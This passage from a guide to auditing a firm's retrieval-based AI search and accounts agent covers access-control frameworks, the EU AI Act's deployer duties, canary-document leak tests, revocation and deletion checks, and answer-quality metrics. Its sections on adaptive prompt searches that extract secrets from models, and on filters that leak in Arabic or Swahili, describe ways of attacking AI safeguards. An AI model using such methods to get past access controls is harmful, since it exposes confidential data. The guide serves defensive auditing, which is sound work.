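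The auditor needs a history of permissions to test the first criterion. If the document system keeps only today's ACLs, the auditor can't tell whether the clerk was allowed to open a contract in March. The firm would have to start saving permission changes, and the auditor could test this criterion only from then on.

### Published frameworks

These criteria come from the firm's own policies. Published frameworks can help the auditor find gaps in those policies, but most are too general to test an index against.

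*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of 247 control objectives in 18 domains and the accompanying questionnaire of 320 questions. An organisation can publish its own answers in the Alliance's registry (Level 1) or seek certification through a third-party audit (Level 2). An auditor who receives a supplier's questionnaire should ask which level it supports, because a Level 1 entry is the supplier's own account.

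The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines, released in June 2026, turn these objectives into steps for auditors. They include useful checks on caches, such as how the firm clears user data and protects cached answers. The control on need-to-know access is less useful for auditing an index. Its steps cover access to model outputs and dashboards, staff roles and periodic reviews, but they don't include running a test search from an account with restricted permissions.

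Some steps are unrelated to the control they are listed under. Control IAM-18 requires an organisation to limit agents to the tools they need, but its five steps concern users' consent preferences, identity mapping and anonymisation. An auditor could complete them all without finding that an agent had an unnecessary payment tool, so the firm should add its own test.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. Bregkou explains that it sets requirements and high-level objectives, while the matrix describes how to carry them out. By the Alliance's count, the standard fully covers 145 of the matrix's 247 controls, partly covers 97 and omits five. An ISO certificate is therefore useful evidence that a supplier manages AI risks systematically, but it doesn't show that the supplier's search returned only permitted documents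 in a given period.

NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls tailored from a baseline. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project took its current name in October 2026, after an executive order changed the US government's term for AI. NIST has released an annotated outline for predictive AI, but the overlays for language-model assistants and agents, which would be more relevant to the accounts agent, are still proposals. Organisations may use as many or as few of NIST's suggestions as they like.

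The six agencies' joint guidance of May 2026 applies directly to agents. In its summary, CISA recommends limited access, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments. To use these recommendations as audit criteria, the firm has to define "regular", for example as once a quarter and after every change of model.

Singapore issued a framework for agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) lists its four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls and helping users act responsibly. The framework calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, so an auditor could ask which checkpoints the firm chose and why. When it launched the framework, Singapore was still developing guidelines for testing agents.

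### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply only to uses it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk covered by the Act, they must report it and suspend use.

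These duties do not yet apply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI connected with products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Act generally covers systems on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

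Paying supplier invoices isn't among the uses in Annex III, so the accounts agent probably falls outside these duties. They would also apply to a British firm only if it had some connection with the EU, such as output that people use there. If the firm later used the same index to assess job applicants in the EU, it would have to reconsider this and keep its logs for longer than 90 days.

The oversight duty requires more specific evidence than many firms keep. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. An auditor needs the reviewer's name and authority, the trigger for a review, the escalation route, and a record of what happened. This is a good criterion even where the Act doesn't apply. The payment record for order 1203 includes the finance manager's name and the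 decision, but the firm should also write down who decides when the manager is away.

The documents differ in whether the invented firm has to follow them and in how much they help with this audit.

| Document | Must the firm follow it? | Best use in this audit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix and auditing guidelines | Only if a contract requires it or the firm seeks certification | Finding controls that the plan has missed |
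| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if a contract requires it or the firm seeks certification | Checking how the firm assigns responsibility and reviews risks |
| NIST overlays for agents | No, and they are still proposals | None until NIST publishes a draft |
| Joint guidance of May 2026 | No | Setting criteria for agent access and monitoring |
| Singapore's framework | No | Reviewing where people must approve actions |
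| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Only for high-risk uses within its reach, from December 2027 at the earliest | Setting criteria for oversight and log retention |

### Guidance from audit bodies

ISACA offers a white paper called *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* and a qualification in AI audit. In its public summary of the paper, ISACA says that AI has no mature auditing framework and no regulations of its own. The claim about regulations is out of date, since the EU AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025. ISACA advises auditors to concentrate on how an organisation governs AI and connects it to other systems, rather than on the algorithms.

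An auditor following that advice would examine the link between the document system and the index, where permissions can get lost, but the public summary contains no test for finding such a loss. In an ISACA article, *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, Kale (2026) observes that many organisations already have some controls on agents, such as human approval, activity logs and role-based access. An auditor can't infer from these controls that document permissions work, because a search can return forbidden text without triggering an approval or breaking a role's rules.

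The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations, publishes an AI auditing framework that covers governance, management and the role of internal audit. The Institute's general standards on independence and evidence apply to an audit of a search index as they do to any other internal audit.

### When a supplier won't release evidence

A supplier may host the firm's index on the same machines as other customers' indexes. The auditor then needs to know whether another customer could reach the firm's chunks, but the supplier may refuse to share its source code or internal test results. It may have a legitimate reason, since releasing details could expose other customers. The AI Act's rules on cooperation between suppliers, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

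The Cloud Security Alliance suggests using contracts, technical documents, attestations and SOC reports to judge how well a supplier keeps its customers separate. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. The auditor should check that the report includes the service the firm uses and read any exceptions the accountant found.

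A Type 2 report may also not cover the whole audit period. If it covers January to June and the firm's audit runs to the end of October, there is no independent evidence for the last four months. The supplier may provide a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the letter is only the supplier's own statement.

A certificate can also cover less than its name suggests. Bregkou describes AIUC-1, a certification for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It has no counterpart for 104 of the matrix's 247 controls, and it deliberately leaves 97 of those, including physical security and business continuity, to other standards. An AIUC-1 certificate alone is therefore not evidence that the supplier controls who can enter its data centre.

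The auditor may be able to read confidential test results at the supplier's office without taking copies. With the supplier's permission, the firm could also open two test accounts, put a marked document in one and search for it from the other. If the search finds the document, the separation between the accounts has failed, but if it doesn't, the test shows only that this way of reaching the document did not work that day.

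An organisation's policies may also prevent auditors from checking logs for sensitive data. In that case, the Cloud Security Alliance allows them to cite the policy and skip the step, or to examine logs from a test environment. Auditors can use test logs to check whether the software masks an invented salary, but not whether the real logs contain real salaries. An auditor who skips the step should say so in the conclusion, because readers may otherwise assume that someone checked the logs.

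If none of these routes provides enough evidence, the auditor should report that the audit could not determine whether the control meets its criterion. The firm then has to decide whether to accept the uncertainty. It could move the salary records and board papers to an index on its own servers, so they no longer depend on the supplier's separation of customers. It could also negotiate access to evidence when it renews the contract. The guidelines tell auditors to check that contracts include audit requirements, and a firm has the most leverage over those terms before it signs.

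## Testing a retrieval system's controls and answers

The access tests should come first. The most serious risk in the audit plan is that the clerk receives text from a forbidden document. If this happens in a test, the firm may have to switch off the search before measuring the quality of its answers.

### Planting marked documents

If an auditor searches from the clerk's account and sees no salary records, the filter may have blocked them, or the search may have ranked other documents higher. To find out which, the auditor can write a document containing a fact that appears nowhere else, put it in a folder the clerk can't open, and ask a question that only this document answers.

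A hypothetical firm's auditor could plant 60 fake documents among the salary records and board papers. One might give a fictional project called Larkspur a budget of £417,302. Each document needs a unique fact so that the auditor can trace a leak to the document it came from.

*ContextLeak* (2025) uses several kinds of marker, including random strings of 64 characters and false statements such as "The sun rises in the west". A random string is easy for software to find, but a model that paraphrases the document may leave it out. An invented fact is more likely to survive paraphrasing, so each planted document should contain both. The question must not contain the marker, because the model could copy it from there. *Mind the Hook* (2026) planted 50 invented email addresses, one per document, and kept the distinctive parts of the addresses out of the questions that targeted them.

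The auditor should also have a director who may open the document ask the same question. If the director can't find it either, the clerk's empty result doesn't show that the access controls worked. The auditor should also run the test with the document removed. *AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs its tests in this way to distinguish access failures from facts that a model memorised in training.

Finally, the auditor should switch off the permission filter in a test copy of the system and confirm that the test reports a leak. Sibo Liu similarly introduced 71 deliberate faults into an earlier version of the labelled conversation memory, and the tests caught all of them.

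### Searching as each role

The auditor needs a test account for each role, with the same group memberships as real staff. An administrator's "view as" feature is a poor substitute because it may run different code from a real user's session. The auditor should also send questions through the accounts agent, whose task grant may be narrower than the clerk's own access.

The auditor should vary the wording of the questions wherever a model or text filter helps decide access. Liu and colleagues describe a company confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74% when questions left out the project's name. Another filter blocked English attempts to extract data but leaked data in 7.5% of Arabic tests and 17.5% of Swahili tests.

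Suppose the auditor uses the clerk's account to ask five questions about each of the 60 planted documents, making 300 tests. Software then looks for the markers at three points.

| Where the software looks | Tests in which it finds a marker |
|---|---|
| Passages the search returned | 6 |
| Prompt sent to the model | 6 |
| Answer shown to the clerk | 1 |

An auditor who read only the answers would report one leak instead of six. In the other five tests, the model received forbidden text and didn't use it, but the text might appear in an answer to another question or from a newer model. All six tests fail the criterion because it covers every passage in the results.

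### Withdrawing access and timing the delay

The next test measures how long the clerk can still get text from a document after losing access to it. The auditor plants a contract that the clerk is allowed to open and asks about it at 9:40. At 10:00 the owner withdraws the clerk's access, and a script starts repeating the question every ten seconds, alternating between new wordings, which force a new search, and the original wording, which may return a stored answer. The auditor also repeats the question in the conversation that was already open.

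| Route | How long the clerk still received the text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New search | Less than 10 seconds | The live check refused the document |
| Stored answer | 40 minutes | The cache kept the answer for an hour |
| Open conversation | More than 4 hours, when the test ended | The passage was still in the prompt |

Timing should start when the owner withdraws the right and stop when the service last returns the text. An "access removed" message on the administrator's screen is not enough to show that access has ended. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) argues that when a system sends out revocations immediately, most of the damage occurs between sending the revocation and receiving confirmation.

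A 40-minute delay exposes far more to a fast script than to a clerk, as a stolen token does. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* argues that limiting the number of uses caps the exposure no matter how fast the requests come, which an expiry time can't do.

The live check can hide a fault in the permission labels. The auditor should repeat the test on a copy with live checks switched off, and withdraw access just after a label update. If the text doesn't disappear within four hours, the labels aren't updating as designed.

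### Tracing passages to approved sources

For the content tests, the auditor takes a random sample of chunks and traces each to an approved document. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) lists the details that make tracing possible: the document's identifier, source and version; the batch it arrived in; the embedding model's version; the chunk's parent; and the embedding's identifier. The auditor compares the chunk's text with the approved version and checks that the document has an owner and has not expired.

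Long documents have more chunks, so a random sample of chunks is unlikely to include a one-page letter with bank details. The auditor should draw a separate sample of documents, and perhaps check every document that contains an account number. The auditor should also trace some documents from the approved folder to the index to find any that the indexing software missed.

Software can compare complete lists, so the auditor needs to sample only where someone has to read the text. The index in the audit plan contains 340 documents that the document system no longer lists. A random sample of 300 documents from the index would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, while a comparison of the two lists would find all 340.

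### Confirming that deleted documents are gone

The auditor can also test deletion when removing the planted documents at the end of the access tests. Before deleting them, the auditor asks the agent questions about them so that its cache and memory contain facts from the documents. Afterward, the auditor searches for the markers in new results, stored answers, summaries and memory.

Deleted records can remain on disk even when a search no longer returns them. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from the database ChromaDB. Its normal interface no longer returned them, but the folder stayed the same size and the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. Another database, Weaviate, grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletions. The auditor should therefore ask the index's administrator either to examine the files or to show that the firm encrypted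 the records and destroyed every copy of the key.

Backups need a separate test. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* warns that snapshots can preserve hidden embeddings, so the system must keep its deletion markers and apply them whenever it restores or rebuilds the index. The auditor can restore yesterday's backup on a test server and search for a document deleted today.

Some systems keep outdated facts but mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five agent-memory systems respected such marks. They loaded an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question and gave the results to an agent. Two systems returned both policies, one by default and the other with a setting changed. Both systems ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

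For the invented firm, this test would use a contract whose payment term has changed from 60 days to 30. The question should be an ordinary one, such as when the invoice is due. Asking for the "current" terms could help the search find the newer version, and a busy clerk might leave that word out.

### Repeating the tests after a change

Xu, Weytjens and colleagues (2025), in *RAGOps*, argue that ensuring a retrieval system is reliable requires testing both the whole pipeline and each component. They particularly emphasize the data, which keeps changing after the developers have finished. The firm can delay some tests after a change, but it should know which ones it must repeat immediately.

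| Change | Tests to repeat first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New answering model | Answers, citations and marker leaks | The model may use the same passages differently |
| New embedding model | Retrieval and access | Every ranking can change |
| New chunking method | Access, tracing, deletion and retrieval | Every chunk is new and needs its permission label again |
| New document source | Access and tracing | Its permissions may work differently |

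The firm should ask the same questions before and after the change and compare the answers one by one, because the total score can stay the same while the errors change. For example, the old and new models might each answer 188 of 200 questions correctly, even though the new model fixed seven errors and introduced seven others, including one about when a large invoice is due.

A firm with few test questions can generate more. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) provides 500,000 synthetic company documents, 500 questions, and software for creating similar sets for other industries. Synthetic sets are useful for comparing search methods, but they don't test whether the firm's own contracts have the right labels.

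Deliberately introducing faults is another good way to test a system. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) includes outdated indexes, damaged metadata, conflicting evidence and tools that return only part of their output. It accepts some non-answers as correct, because a system should give no answer when it has denied access to the only relevant document. A correct-looking answer from an outdated document should earn no credit.

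### How many tests are enough?

The number of tests matters most when the auditor finds no leaks, because the next test might still have found one.

If the true leak rate is *p* and the auditor runs *n* independent random tests, the chance of finding no leak is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Suppose the firm fixes the cause of its six failures and the auditor runs new tests without finding a leak.

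| Random tests with no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 300 tests find no leaks, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. If the firm's staff make 2,000 similar searches a day, there could still be up to 20 leaks a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no leaks. At five seconds each, a script could finish them in just over four hours.

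A test that finds no leaks can be weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues cite a system that leaked data between customers in 0.2% of queries. After its developers enforced access inside the database, 1,000 queries produced no leaks. But if the rate had stayed at 0.2%, there would still have been a 14% chance of finding no leaks in 1,000 queries. The design of the new control is therefore better evidence than the test result that the leaks have stopped.

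The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. The auditor's 300 tests used five questions for each of 60 documents. If a missing label exposes a document regardless of the question, asking five questions about it is little better than asking one. In the worst case, the 300 tests count as only 60 independent ones, and the upper bound is 4.9%. *LayerRAG-Bench* allows for this by treating its 240 tasks as variations on 80 policies.

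Some faults come and go. Suppose one of the firm's five search servers still runs an old filter, and each request goes to a server at random. The test then fails in 20% of runs, and the chance that five runs all miss the fault is:

0.8⁵ = 0.33, or 33%

It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The auditor could run each of the most important tests 14 times, or send one request directly to each server.

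### Attackers don't choose questions at random

Random tests estimate how often ordinary questions cause a leak. An attacker needs only one question that works, and can keep looking for it and reuse it once found. If one wording in 10,000 causes a leak, 3,000 random tests have a 74% chance of missing it.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited audit can miss. They trained invented secrets into language models, trained the models to refuse to reveal them, and recorded the response to every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt revealed the secret. An auditor who tried 256 prompts at random would be expected to find no leak in 41% of those combinations. If only one prompt revealed a secret, the auditor would have to try 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to have a 95%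 chance of finding the leak.

Those secrets were in the models' parameters, so the percentages don't apply to a search index with a permission filter. The same arithmetic still applies: if 256 of 4,096 prompts are tested and none leaks, the 95% upper bound is 46 leaking prompts.

Choosing prompts strategically helps only if the tester gets useful feedback. Feng and Stiller tried a method that favoured prompts similar to those that had already leaked secrets, but it typically missed about as many secrets as random choice because it had no useful feedback until it found its first leak. A different search, which scored each response by how much of the secret it contained, missed 82% of secrets after 16 queries and 51% after 256. A skilled tester should therefore see the answers, the retrieved passages and the passages' scores, and have time to adapt.

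Published research rarely tests defences against attackers who ask several questions and adapt them to the replies. Of the 118 defence studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, only 11 allowed this, while 51 limited the attacker to a single query. In their survey of secure retrieval, Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack studies covered attacks that target unknown future questions or extract large parts of a collection, but only one of 15 evaluation studies focused on such attacks.

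The auditor should report random tests separately from searches for failures, because only random tests support an estimate of how often the system fails. For a search, the auditor can report what the tester tried, for how long, and what worked.

### Measuring retrieval and answers separately

When an answer is wrong, the search may have missed the right passage, or the model may have misused it. A quick test is to give the model the right passages by hand. If the answer becomes correct, retrieval was probably at fault; otherwise, the fault lies in generation.

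Measuring these failures across many questions takes at least four numbers:

- Recall at *k* is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top *k* results.
- Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* results that are relevant.
- Claim support is the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved passages support.
- Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a passage supporting the claim.

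Suppose the clerk asks for the stationery supplier's payment and delivery terms, and the search returns five passages.

| Rank | Passage | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract: payment is due 30 days after delivery | Yes |
| 2 | Contract: 2% discount for payment within 10 days | Yes |
| 3 | Last year's price list: delivery costs £6 | No |
| 4 | Contract: delivery is free above £100 | Yes |
| 5 | A form for ordering pens | No |

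The contract also sets 4% interest on late payments, but that passage ranked twelfth. Three of the four relevant passages are in the top five, so recall at 5 is 3/4, or 75%. Three of the five results are relevant, so precision at 5 is 3/5, or 60%.

The model then writes an answer with four claims.

| Claim | Passage cited | Do the results support it? | Does the cited passage support it? | Is it true? |
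|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment is due in 30 days | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is a 2% discount for paying within 10 days | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delivery costs £6 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Late payments incur 8% interest | 2 | No | No | No |

Claim support is 3/4, or 75%, and citation accuracy is 2/4, or 50%. Only two of the four claims are true.

Each error needs a different remedy. The discount is correct but has the wrong citation. The delivery charge is cited accurately, but its source should have expired, and the model used that source instead of the contract. The interest rate error began as a retrieval failure, and the model made it worse by inventing a figure instead of leaving the rate out.

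Recall is the hardest of these to measure, because the auditor has to know every relevant passage among 600,000 chunks. An easier method is to start with a document, write a question it answers, and check whether the search finds the document.

### RAGChecker

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of analysis. One model splits the system's answer and a correct reference answer into individual claims, and a checking model decides whether a given text supports each claim. RAGChecker can trace an error to the search or to the answering model by comparing the answer, the reference and the retrieved passages.

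In the stationery example, it would calculate a claim recall of 3/4, which is the share of reference claims that the retrieved passages contain. Context utilisation, the share of those retrieved claims that the model used, is 2/3 because the model left out free delivery. One of the four claims in the answer is a hallucination, a wrong claim that appears in no retrieved passage. Another, the £6 charge, is an error taken from an irrelevant passage.

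Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions. In the best one, which used GPT-4, 28.9% of claims were errors drawn from passages that also contained relevant information. Another 3.5% were errors from irrelevant passages, and 5.7% were hallucinations. The models are old, so current rates will differ, but the breakdown shows why a search can find the right page and still lead to a wrong answer.

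RAGChecker can also show when a change increases errors, which the firm would miss if it tracked only recall. When Ru and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from five to 20, claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%, but errors taken from the passages also rose slightly, from 34.0% to 35.4% of claims.

### Checking a model that grades answers

A model used as a grader can also be wrong, so people have to check it. Ru and colleagues had two annotators compare 280 pairs of answers. RAGChecker's scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.62 with human preferences, compared with 0.70 between the annotators. The best competing method reached 0.48. RAGChecker therefore came fairly close to human consistency in ranking answers, but these correlations don't show how often it misjudges a single claim about a payment date.

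The hypothetical firm can measure that directly by having two people who know the contracts label 200 claims without seeing the grader's decisions, then resolve their disagreements. Suppose they find that 180 claims are supported and 20 are not.

| People's label | Grader says supported | Grader says unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 4 |
| Unsupported | 8 | 12 |

The grader agrees with people on 188 of the 200 claims, or 94%, but a grader that approved every claim would score 90%. This grader approves eight of the 20 unsupported claims, or 40%, and those are the errors the firm most needs to catch.

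With only 20 unsupported claims, the grader's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The auditor can narrow this range by adding deliberate errors to correct answers, such as changing 30 days to 60. These may be easier to spot than natural errors, so the auditor should report results for the two kinds separately.

If the grader returns no verdict, the auditor should count that case instead of dropping it. The firm has to repeat the comparison when it changes the grader's model or instructions, because an apparent improvement in the answers might otherwise come from a more lenient grader.

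### Cited documents and influential documents

A citation shows which source the model named, but other passages in the prompt may have affected the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) calls this difference the citation-influence gap. Its system checks whether the answer is correct, whether its citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the output.

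The system answered 53.5% of 7,405 HotpotQA questions correctly and had an average citation score of 71.6%. It therefore often cited the right documents but gave the wrong answer. The citation score only compares document titles, so it doesn't show whether a cited passage supports a particular claim.

The evidence for the gap between cited and influential documents comes from one question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two expected documents. Faizan and Alharthi then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. They classified one cited document as having weak influence and seven uncited documents as influential.

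This is weak evidence that the uncited documents mattered. The influence score mostly measures changes in wording, and the threshold for "influential" depends on the median score for that question. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the documents labelled weak must have scored at least about 0.65. Removing almost any document may have changed how the small model worded its answer. Faizan and Alharthi did not run the removal test on the full set of questions, so its results can't show how common the gap is.

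The method is still useful for investigating a disputed answer. If the clerk scheduled a payment from an answer that cited the current contract, the auditor could remove last year's contract from the prompt, rerun it and see whether the payment date changes. The auditor should compare the dates, not the wording. The auditor should also repeat the test with an unrelated passage of similar length removed instead.

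### Does the selected document reach the model?

A retrieval system can select the right document but fail to deliver it to the model that writes the answer. Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* They gave three models 600 questions about tables whose cells link to Wikipedia passages and had each model select a link. In 1,463 cases, the choice matched the passage that the dataset linked to the answer. The researchers then compared nine ways of fetching that passage.

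| How the system fetched the selected passage | Missing from the top five, out of 1,463 |
|---|---|
| Exact identifier | 0 |
| Keyword search of the text | 389 (26.6%) |
| Embedding search | 65 (4.4%) |
| Combined search with re-ranking | 14 (1.0%) |

Every search was given the exact title of the passage it was meant to find, but could still miss it. Of the 14 passages that the combined search missed, six ranked seventh or eighth, so returning more results would have included them. The other eight were not in the top 20.

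In 64 cases chosen because earlier answers had depended on a particular passage, removing that passage reduced the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points. Removing a different passage of similar length had little effect, which shows that the loss came from the missing passage and not simply from a shorter prompt. The effect would be smaller in ordinary cases.

The purchasing system may already give the accounts agent the contract number for an order. If so, the agent should fetch that contract by number and use search only for additional passages. The auditor can test this by listing the contract numbers the agent selected and checking whether each contract appears in the prompt.

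Vohra and colleagues also warn against calculating a pass rate only from the tests that finished. If one of two tests is missing from a run, the other can still give a pass rate of 100%. Similarly, if 12 of the firm's 300 access tests time out and the other 288 pass, the auditor should report an incomplete run and investigate the 12. They may have timed out for the same reason, such as a live check that stops responding under load.

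### A sample finding

An audit finding compares what should happen with what did happen, then explains the cause, the effect and the remedy. The 40-minute delay in the revocation test could produce this one:

| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Only people who may open every source may receive a stored answer. |
| Condition | The clerk's test account lost access to a contract at 10:00 but received a stored answer based on it until 10:40. |
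| Cause | The cache checks sources against a copy of the person's permissions saved at login, not against their current permissions. |
| Effect | People can read stored answers for up to an hour after losing access. Since 1 August, five people have received 23 such answers. None used salary records or board papers. |
| Remedy | The IT manager will make the cache check current permissions before it reuses an answer, within two weeks. The auditor will then repeat the test. |

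The condition includes times so that someone else can repeat the test and compare results. The cause must be based on evidence, in this case the cache's settings and log. An auditor who only suspects the cause should say so in the finding, because the firm might otherwise fix the wrong component. The effect lists what could happen separately from what the log shows did happen, which helps the firm decide how urgent the repair is.

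Shortening the cache's lifetime from an hour to five minutes would reduce the delay but not fix its cause. The passage that remained in the open conversation needs a separate finding, because fixing the cache would not remove it.
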